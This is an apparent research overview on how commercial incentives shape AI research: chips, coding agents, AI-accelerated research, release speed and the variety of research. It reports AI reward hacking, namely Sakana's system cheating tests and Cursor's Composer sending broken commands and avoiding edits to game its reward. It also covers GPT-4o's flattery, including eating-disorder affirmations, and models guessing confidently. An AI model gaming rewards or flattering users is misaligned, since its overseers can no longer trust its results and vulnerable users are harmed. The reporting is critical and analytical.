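Several chip families compete, which gives researchers some choice. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. The total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s. But like Nvidia's chips, TPUs and Amazon's chips get most of their speed from matrix multiplication, so competition between them does more to lower prices than to help model designs that rely on other operations.

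Switching chips also takes work, even when the model stays the same. Google Cloud warns in *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* that a model designed for one generation of Nvidia chips may not make full use of the next without changes. Forkast reports that in another agent benchmark, AgentPerf, a GB300 system ran 91,507 agents per megawatt and a system with AMD's MI355X ran 3,551. The benchmark's team set up the AMD system, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

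GPUs can still run almost any program, though some run slowly. Gu and Dao were able to show that the first Mamba worked before they adapted it to the matrix circuits. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises researchers to write algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, because this helps create a market for that hardware. The advice works best when researchers can show with a small model that an idea is promising. Ideas whose benefits appear only in large models need far more compute to test, so a sixteenfold loss of speed would be very expensive.

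Developing a chip for an unusual AI design is more affordable than it used to be, at least relative to the industry's spending. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Ten times the upper figure would still be about 2% of the $34.5 billion that Anthropic's lenders are putting into Google's chips. Time and uncertain demand are probably bigger obstacles than development cost. A company with five-year chip leases also has to judge a new design by how well it runs on those chips.

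AI could make unusual designs easier to try by writing the low-level code that gets the most out of a chip. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut the model's training time by 1%, and that this kind of optimisation took days instead of weeks. Early attempts were unreliable, though. On *KernelBench* (2025), the best models matched the speed of standard software in fewer than 20% of tasks, and Sakana AI had to withdraw claims of very large gains after its system found ways to cheat the tests. Models have since improved a great deal. Better AI-written code should help unusual designs most, because engineers have already spent years optimising the code for transformers, but it can't add circuits that a chip lacks.

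## Why has so much research gone into coding and agents?

AI companies put so much research into coding agents because customers pay for them and because software can check whether code works, which makes it unusually easy to train models to program. The companies also use the agents to develop their next models. This probably speeds up capability research, though by less than the most striking figures suggest. How much the focus on coding harms science is harder to judge, because scientific AI often needs little money and general models have begun to make discoveries too.

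### How concentrated is the research?

The evidence is clearest for sales. By November 2026, agents of all kinds accounted for more than half of the spending on OpenRouter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in $2.5 billion a year and growing, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). That was between 5% and 28% of Anthropic's total annualised revenue, depending on the date of the figure, because the total grew about fivefold in the first five months of the year. Coding's full share must be higher, because other companies' programming tools also run on Claude. PitchBook sees Anthropic's reliance on coding as both a strength and a risk, since the company would suffer if demand for coding levelled off.

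Another widely quoted figure puts Anthropic's share of the business market for coding models at 54%. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* points out that this comes from a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The same survey gave Anthropic 40% of business spending on all language models. These figures show that Anthropic does especially well in coding, but they don't measure how much of the industry's money comes from coding.

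Much less is public about research budgets. Companies train agents in environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a software project with tests or a copy of an online shop. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, but that figure covers other computer work besides programming, and the company may never spend the money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that companies' staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Epoch AI archives job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI daily. These can show which skills a company is short of, but not what its current researchers work on.

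OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%.

### Why checkable work is easier to train

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt the model makes. Training software can score a programming task within seconds or minutes by running a set of tests. An experienced person has to read a business plan to score it, and nobody knows for years whether the plan would have worked. If a training run needed 500,000 attempts and an expert paid $60 an hour took ten minutes to judge each one, the judging would cost $5 million and take about 83,000 hours.

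Another AI model can do the judging, but it makes mistakes. Suppose it gives good attempts a score of 1 and bad ones 0, and is right with probability *q*. The average difference in score between a good and a bad attempt is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

With a perfect judge, the average scores of right and wrong answers differ by 1. With a judge that is right 70% of the time, they differ by 0.4. The number of attempts needed to detect a difference through random noise is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the square of the difference, so the weaker judge needs about six times as many. Extra attempts help only if the judge's mistakes are random. If it always gives higher scores to long, confident answers, the model learns to write that way.

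AI has progressed rapidly at programming, but programming is both profitable and easy to check, so finding out which of the two matters more requires looking at other kinds of work.

| Work | Expected progress if market value matters most | Expected progress if ease of checking matters most | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Mathematical proofs | Slow | Fast | Fast |
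| Running a business | Fast | Slow | Little measured effect |

Few customers pay for mathematical proofs, but a program can compare a numerical answer with the right one and verify every step of an argument written in a proof language such as Lean. Even critics accept that progress has been fast. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, acknowledged that language models had solved important open problems in several fields within a few months. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that their statement came a week after AI had settled one of the biggest open problems in mathematics.

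Mathematics is an imperfect test, though, because a famous proof brings publicity, which can attract customers, investors and staff. Practice at mathematics may also improve a model's reasoning in general. AI companies invest in the subject too. kubuondr (2026), a mathematician in Madrid, reports that a Fields medallist left academia for OpenAI on the day of the award. Progress in mathematics shows that a skill can improve quickly without direct sales, but companies may still have commercial motives for improving it.

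The evidence on valuable work that is hard to check is weaker still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Most of that period predates the best agents, and firms take time to change how they work, so the answers may reflect slow adoption rather than weak models.

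AI research offers a closer comparison. In companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, where every attempt gets a score. The models did poorly at complex debugging, even though it is usually easy to confirm that a bug has gone, so ease of checking can't fully explain these results.

Once a company works on a skill, how quickly it improves seems to depend more on how easily the results can be checked than on the skill's market value. Market value may still determine which checkable skills companies work on.

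### Closing the loop

AI companies also use their own coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's staff wrote all the code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a possible next stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop," agents would build and train new models themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software.

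In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) says the core of Anthropic's business plan is closing the loop, meaning using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz also takes the company to be claiming that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If other companies believe the same, competition gives them all a reason to work on coding agents beyond what customers would pay for. A company might reasonably choose to build a better coding agent over a better writing assistant even if both would earn the same.

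Anthropic went further in the version it filed on 2 November, saying that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as quoted by Rijo. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safety measures for increasingly capable models. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) adds that the warning rests on internal estimates and expectations for the next models, and that Anthropic believes no existing model has reached the threshold. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously failed to notice large increases in the speed of its research when they happened.

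The claim to be on the verge of self-improving AI could attract buyers, but it appears among the prospectus's risks, where companies have a legal reason to mention anything that could go wrong. The admission about past increases is also unflattering, and it makes the warning harder to interpret. If Anthropic couldn't tell when its research sped up before, it probably can't forecast the next increase very precisely either.

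### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The available figures range from less than twofold to eightfold, largely because they measure different things. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, surveyed technical workers. Anthropic surveyed its own staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects the results of both surveys and Anthropic's count of code.

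| Measurement | Increase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4- to 2-fold productivity | Workers estimate their own gains |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold productivity | Staff judge their own company's product |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8-fold | More code isn't necessarily more progress |

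Even if the eightfold figure measured useful programming, research as a whole would speed up much less, because researchers would still have to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and work out what the results mean. If programming takes 40% of a project's time and agents make programming eight times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.4/8 = 0.65 of its original time, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast.

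A similar limit applies to the models. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the efficiency of two steps that training can't do without. If their compute costs add up, the overall efficiency *A* follows from

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

If research consisted of two steps that each used half the compute, and AI agents made one of them ten times as efficient, total compute would fall to 55% of what it was. That is a 1.8-fold gain, and further work on the same step could never bring the total gain above twofold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts. It predicts that AI will help most with steps that are easy to check, such as making inference faster, and less with designing new kinds of model. Agents could then speed up research for a year or two before the steps they are bad at limit further progress.

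The paper estimates that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. That compounds to about a fourfold increase over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, each point would need to raise productivity by about 15%, or roughly ninefold over the same range. The gain per point seems to be rising. The estimate relies on engineers' self-reports.

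The most direct study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusual access to the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Some of the best data on this question is therefore commercially secret. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

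AI now helps researchers with more than writing code. TasteVal found that the best models also choose small experiments more efficiently than human experts. Work on coding agents has therefore very likely sped up capability research more than the same effort on a product researchers can't use would have. The gain is smaller if large experiments are the bottleneck.

The progress may also be uneven. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. In its model, AI can keep getting better at improving AI without getting much better at anything else. The paper adds that in practice the capabilities that improve quickly would probably include much of mathematics and programming, and that gains could later spread to work that is harder to check.

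### The Fields medallists' objection

When a skill is easy to check, pursuing it can draw effort away from the purpose that made it valuable. Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and 23 other Fields medallists make this complaint in their declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark, and write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*).

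第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026) gives the 25 Fields medalists' argument in detail. Solving a famous open problem used to be a sign of progress because whoever solved it had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then explained and simplified that idea, sometimes over decades, until students could learn it and people in other fields could use it. If AI companies determine whether statements are true or false as fast as possible, they can solve famous problems without finding new ideas.

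The medallists also say that companies have announced some solutions too hastily to write them up properly, identify what is new or cite earlier work, which raises questions of credit and plagiarism. They worry about training too, because students learn to do research by struggling with problems, and new ideas survive only if mathematicians develop them and pass them on. Harris (2026) had complained in June, in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, that the industry's publicity gives people a distorted picture of what mathematics is for.

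The declaration drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Tao acknowledged that the signatories had written it in a week without consulting widely. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that understanding is the point but argues that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. They already accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof spans thousands of pages and no one person can fully absorb it. He argues that a community could study an AI's proof in the same way.

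Nguyen works for one of the companies under criticism, but the comparison is partly fair. It is weaker if proofs arrive faster than people can study them, because mathematicians had decades to absorb the classification. The medallists object largely to the speed.

Famous problems are good benchmarks for capability progress because they are hard, their answers aren't in the training data, and success is fairly easy to confirm. But a race for proofs that nobody has time to understand is a distortion if the goal is scientific value, because such proofs contribute less than one that opens up a field. Commercial pressure probably makes this distortion worse by rewarding early announcements, though a publicly funded laboratory that wanted to test its models might well pick the same problems.

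### Does AI for science get too little?

A broader complaint is that the industry neglects AI built for science. The best-known supporter of this view is Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He has said that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer". But ChatGPT's success meant that Google needed a competing product.

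Dubach (2026) bases an argument on these remarks in *Do Not Disturb My Circles*. Training AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 of Google's chips, which would cost roughly $1 million at public rental prices. The system has predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, and more than 3 million scientists have used it. By Dubach's figures, OpenAI was spending about $6.3 million a day on inference in 2024.

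Weather forecasting is another example. Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model, published in 2023, on 32 chips in about four weeks. GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures in its evaluation.

The $1 million excludes salaries, failed experiments and the decades of laboratory work that produced the protein structures AlphaFold learned from. Even so, such systems are very cheap by the industry's standards, so serving customers can't have crowded out AlphaFold's successors by using up the chips. Dubach accepts this but argues that the scarce resource is people, because researchers who might have built scientific systems have gone to work on chatbots. The evidence is that 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in the private sector in 2023, up from about 20% two decades earlier. But AlphaFold also came from a company, so researchers who take jobs in industry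 haven't necessarily given up science.

Commercial revenue also pays for scientific research, a point Dubach answers with the history of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T. Its scientists invented the transistor and won ten Nobel Prizes. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984 and competition arrived, the number of researchers fell from about 1,300 to 500 by 2002. Customers' money funded Bell Labs both before and after the break-up, so the example is evidence that competition harms research, not that selling products does. Before ChatGPT, DeepMind was in a similar position to Bell Labs under the monopoly, with funding from Google's advertising profits and no product deadlines.

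DeepMind's scientific work continued after the race began. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs has 18 or 19 drug programmes, and its newest system succeeds on 50% of the hardest cases in one test of how drugs bind to proteins, compared with 23% for AlphaFold 3. Drug companies pay for such tools. Research is more likely to be neglected when it has no rich buyer. AlphaFold's free database helps researchers who study malaria, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, which affect hundreds of millions of people but attract little money from drug companies.

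General models have also begun to contribute to science directly. Language models solved the open problems that impressed the Fields medallists, and some mathematicians now credit AI with a substantial part of their research. Dubach's claim that chatbots share little with scientific AI beyond their design seems outdated for mathematics, but it is more accurate for biology. A language model can't work out an unknown protein's shape the way it works out a proof, and confirming that a drug is safe still requires a trial in patients, however much computing is available.

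AlphaFold and GraphCast also help to separate the two explanations for the focus on coding, ease of checking and market value. Both had plenty of past results to check their predictions against, and both succeeded quickly with small budgets. If companies chose projects only by how easily results can be checked, they would probably have built many more such systems. Few did, which suggests that market value strongly influences what researchers work on.

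Hassabis estimates that his careful route to human-level AI could have taken a decade or two longer. By that comparison, the commercial race has sped up capability research a great deal while delaying some science. General models may make up for the delay if they learn to do what specialised systems do now, but people with diseases that those systems might have helped treat would still have waited longer for treatment. AI companies could have done more science without doing much less coding. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned at least $610 billion of capital spending for the year. One per cent of that is 19 times the $320 million that the American government put into the first round of its Genesis Mission for AI in science.

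## Does releasing products quickly teach researchers more, or mislead them?

Fast releases can both teach researchers and mislead them. Users find failures that a company's own tests miss, and the company can train its next model on their reactions. But people tend to reward flattery and confident guesses, so a company that trains for approval can end up with a worse model that still gets good scores. Learning from users seems to work best for tasks like programming, where users soon find out whether the model helped.

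### What users reveal

Testers can hold only a small number of conversations with a model. Suppose the model fails badly once in 100,000 conversations. If 1,000 testers hold ten conversations each, the chance that any of them will see the failure is less than 10%. Ten million conversations with customers would produce about 100 cases, though somebody still has to notice and report them.

Users also show researchers which abilities matter. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than the company had seen a year earlier. OpenAI then made such conversations a larger part of its safety work.

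Users' reactions are useful for training too. Companies usually train coding agents in simulated projects, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving the agent instructions.

### Training on live use

Cursor, which makes an editor for programmers, trains two models on its customers' reactions. The simpler one, Tab, suggests the programmer's next change to the code and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

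0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

This method needs frequent releases because the training calculation assumes that users are reacting to the version being trained. After each update, Cursor has to give users the new version and collect new reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

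Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Its software turns users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model's parameters.
4. Cursor tests the new version to make sure it hasn't become worse at anything important.
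5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are useful but modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the agent sent an invalid command, so Composer began sending broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the agent was making far fewer edits.

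Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users, because in a simulation a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. This argument is convincing when users dislike the result. A programmer will notice an agent that has stopped writing code, but people may be happy with a chatbot that has learned to flatter them.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

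OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

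An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs data score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs data count for 20% of the reward, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

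The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the good results. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new training signal, whether users approved, so it couldn't show that approval was a poor guide.

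By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to testers' judgement, and sometimes try new versions with volunteers first. It also said problems with personality, deception or reliability could now block a launch even if users liked the model. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

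OpenAI learned within days of the release that its tests had missed the model's flattery. But the flattery wasn't rare, so the small trial would probably have been enough to reveal it if OpenAI had measured it.

The problem extends beyond thumbs buttons to other human ratings. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters who judge answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Both papers are summarising earlier research. A laboratory with no customers would face the same problem if it trained on raters' preferences, but selling a product gives a company far more data of this kind and a financial reason to keep users pleased.

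### The best of 27 scores

Companies also learn from public rankings, and the best known in 2025 was Chatbot Arena. Visitors asked a question and voted for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and the site turned the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and published a score only for the one they released. They also report that Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4, and that the one it made public entered the ranking in second place.

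Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result, because every score is partly luck. Suppose a company tests several equally good versions, and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 10 points. That is roughly the error in Singh and colleagues' own test of two identical models. On average, the highest score will be too high by:

| Versions tested | Expected excess |
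|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the ranking, puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This matches the calculation if the standard error is about 5 points. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger effects, but they report the size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. The simulated versions also differed in quality, so some of the gain came from choosing a better model.

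Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that a difference of this size is within the margin of error, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from such chance differences. Willison criticised LMArena's first response for ignoring this point.

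LMArena argues more convincingly that the excess shrinks after release, because new votes dilute the lucky ones. If a model collects three new votes for every old one, only about a quarter of the excess remains. LMArena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. But a model brings in much of its revenue in its first few months, so an inflated score on launch day can still be valuable.

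Private testing also gives companies more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of LMArena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. LMArena says that any developer can submit versions, and that it shows the best models more often to improve the site for visitors.

Developers can use Arena data to raise their models' scores. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI model judges this test, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Several of the researchers also worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. Still, work that raises one score and little else distorts research if the goal is capability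 progress.

Meta's Llama 4 entry shows how a ranking can mislead outsiders. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the ranking's organisers said that Meta had entered a version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer. They then added the publicly available version.

### Why tests reward guessing

Tests with right and wrong answers can mislead researchers too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam where a blank answer earns nothing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its average score from 60 to 68, but it also produces an average of 32 wrong answers that the model would have avoided by admitting that it didn't know.

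Kalai and colleagues trace some false answers to pretraining, because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but this would lower its score on most tests. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for that answer.

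They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*), and "I don't know" earns 0. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

which is true exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake costs 3 points. The guessing model in the example would then score −28, while it would still score 60 if it admitted ignorance. Cursor's reward for Tab follows the same rule with a threshold of 25%.

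Competition gives companies a stronger reason to care about their rank on benchmarks, but commercial pressure didn't create this problem. School exams have it too, and a laboratory with no customers might use the same benchmarks.

### Different choices under the same pressure

Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that companies have a choice about how often their models guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of, for example, declining to answer. Results for OpenAI's newest models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the figure for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort comes from Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

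| Model and reasoning effort | Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | about 57% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 follows from two other results. It answered 79% of all questions correctly, and its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 67. It therefore got 12% wrong, which is about 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly.

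Google competes for the same customers as OpenAI and Anthropic, so commercial pressure alone doesn't force a company to build models that guess. Google's models have also changed a lot. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, although that was on an older version of the test.

A low error rate doesn't make a model better for every purpose. A model that answered only half the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest would be wrong on 2% of all questions, but it would help with far fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. Customers for whom mistakes are expensive might still prefer it.

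Rankings can also reward models for admitting ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its overall index on accuracy on this test and 5% on avoiding false answers. If OpenAI cut GPT-6.2 Astra's false-answer rate from 59% to 4% without losing accuracy, the model would gain about 2.75 points on the index, more than half of its 5-point lead over its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

### New models every few weeks

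Google gave selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and opened it to paying customers in mid-October. On 28 October, it released the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon, again only to selected users. Huxiu reports that this release came about three hours before Alphabet, Google's parent company, discussed its quarterly results with investors. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two GPT-6.2 models in mid-November.

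The two weeks between Argon and Carbon were long enough to fix a specific fault, but probably too short to develop a model like Carbon from how paying customers used Argon. Carbon scored nine points higher on Artificial Analysis' index, so most of the work on it must have begun earlier. A company can therefore release models quickly without learning much from one before it launches the next.

New versions can also be worse at some things. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a test of questions about code because it was more likely to leave out key facts. There is no evidence that the lower score resulted from a rushed release.

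Fast launches also make published results less reliable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed several of GPT-6 Astra's results on its launch page, including the rate of false answers, first listed as 4.2%. OpenAI said it had corrected the figures to reflect its best estimates. Independent testers are trying to make their results harder to game. By late October, 60% of Artificial Analysis' index used private questions or hidden answers.

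### Research without public release

A company doesn't have to offer its strongest model to everyone. Google first opened Carbon to a few cybersecurity organisations and partners, and Huxiu notes that Google gave no date for a consumer release. A company could go further and use such a model only internally.

A company that kept its best models to itself would still learn a lot from its own staff, who use them every day for programming and research. Cursor's modest gains suggest the company might not lose much progress in coding. It would learn less about how models behave in other jobs or when people ask for personal advice, so its research could become even more focused on coding. Outsiders would also find it harder to check its results.

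In return, researchers would have less reason to please voters or prepare models for a launch date, and the company could use more of its chips for experiments. It would lose income from selling the model directly, though it could still sell smaller models distilled from it. Huxiu reports that Google is developing a distilled version of Carbon that it could afford to offer to a billion users.

Limited releases offer some of the benefits of public use. A few thousand volunteers could reveal a common fault such as flattery, if the company looked for it, but they would probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

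## Has commercial pressure narrowed the range of research?

Commercial pressure has probably reduced the share of exploratory research at the largest AI companies. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Meta describe colleagues who couldn't get enough compute for work outside the main language models. The total amount of exploratory research at these companies may not have fallen, because their budgets have grown so much. University research has also concentrated on language models, although universities don't depend on selling them.

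### Did AI papers become less varied?

On most measures in *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), the variety of AI papers on arXiv rose quickly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Researchers use arXiv to post papers online before journals or conferences publish them. Klinger and his colleagues picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million papers on all subjects posted there up to August 2020, and used software to sort the words in the abstracts into topics. They counted research as more varied if it was spread evenly over many topics and if the topics had little in common.

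They then compared samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company papers covered a narrower range on every measure. They concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems, advertising and ways to run neural networks on graphics chips. The other papers dealt more with health, ethics and law, and with methods outside deep learning.

The difference was less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared the variety of research at 188 companies, universities and other institutions in 18 ways. Companies had less variety in 15 of the comparisons, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. By their rough estimates, the institutions with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, so having products to sell is probably not the only thing that narrows research.

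A 2023 study in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, summarised by MIT Sloan, measured how far AI research had moved into companies. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Alone or with universities, they held the best results on 20 common tests 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. The study measured who did the research, not how varied it was. The field could still be diverse if companies built every large model but used many different designs.

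### Companies build the models but write fewer of the leading papers

Companies still lead in building models. According to Stanford HAI, they produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities produced one. But companies have become less prominent in published research.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used the acknowledgements in papers from ten leading conferences to identify who funded the work. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted AI papers on arXiv by the type of institution their authors worked for.

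| Companies' part in published research | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers with a company author | 22% in 2000 | 38% in 2020 | MIT Sloan |
| Conference papers with company funding | 11% in 2020 | 9% in 2022 | Gnewuch and Ruas |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | 19 in 2022 | 6 in 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| AI papers on arXiv by company authors only | 5.8% in 2021 | 5.8% in 2025 | Maganur and Kejriwal |

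The last row shows no decline. Because the total grew so fast, companies posted more than three times as many of these papers in 2025 as in 2021. But Maganur and Kejriwal couldn't identify the authors' employers for more than a third of the 2025 papers.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, analysed 56,800 papers from five conferences and found that the share with a company author had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. They suggest that companies now mainly publish work that no longer gives them an advantage. If so, a study like Klinger and colleagues' would provide little evidence of what companies research today.

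Published papers are still a good guide to university research, which has clearly concentrated on large language models. *LLLMs* (2025) found that by late 2024, more than 75% of the papers at ACL, the main conference on language processing, were about these models. That share overstates the loss of variety, because papers about language models can take very different approaches, and about a third of them examined the models' limitations.

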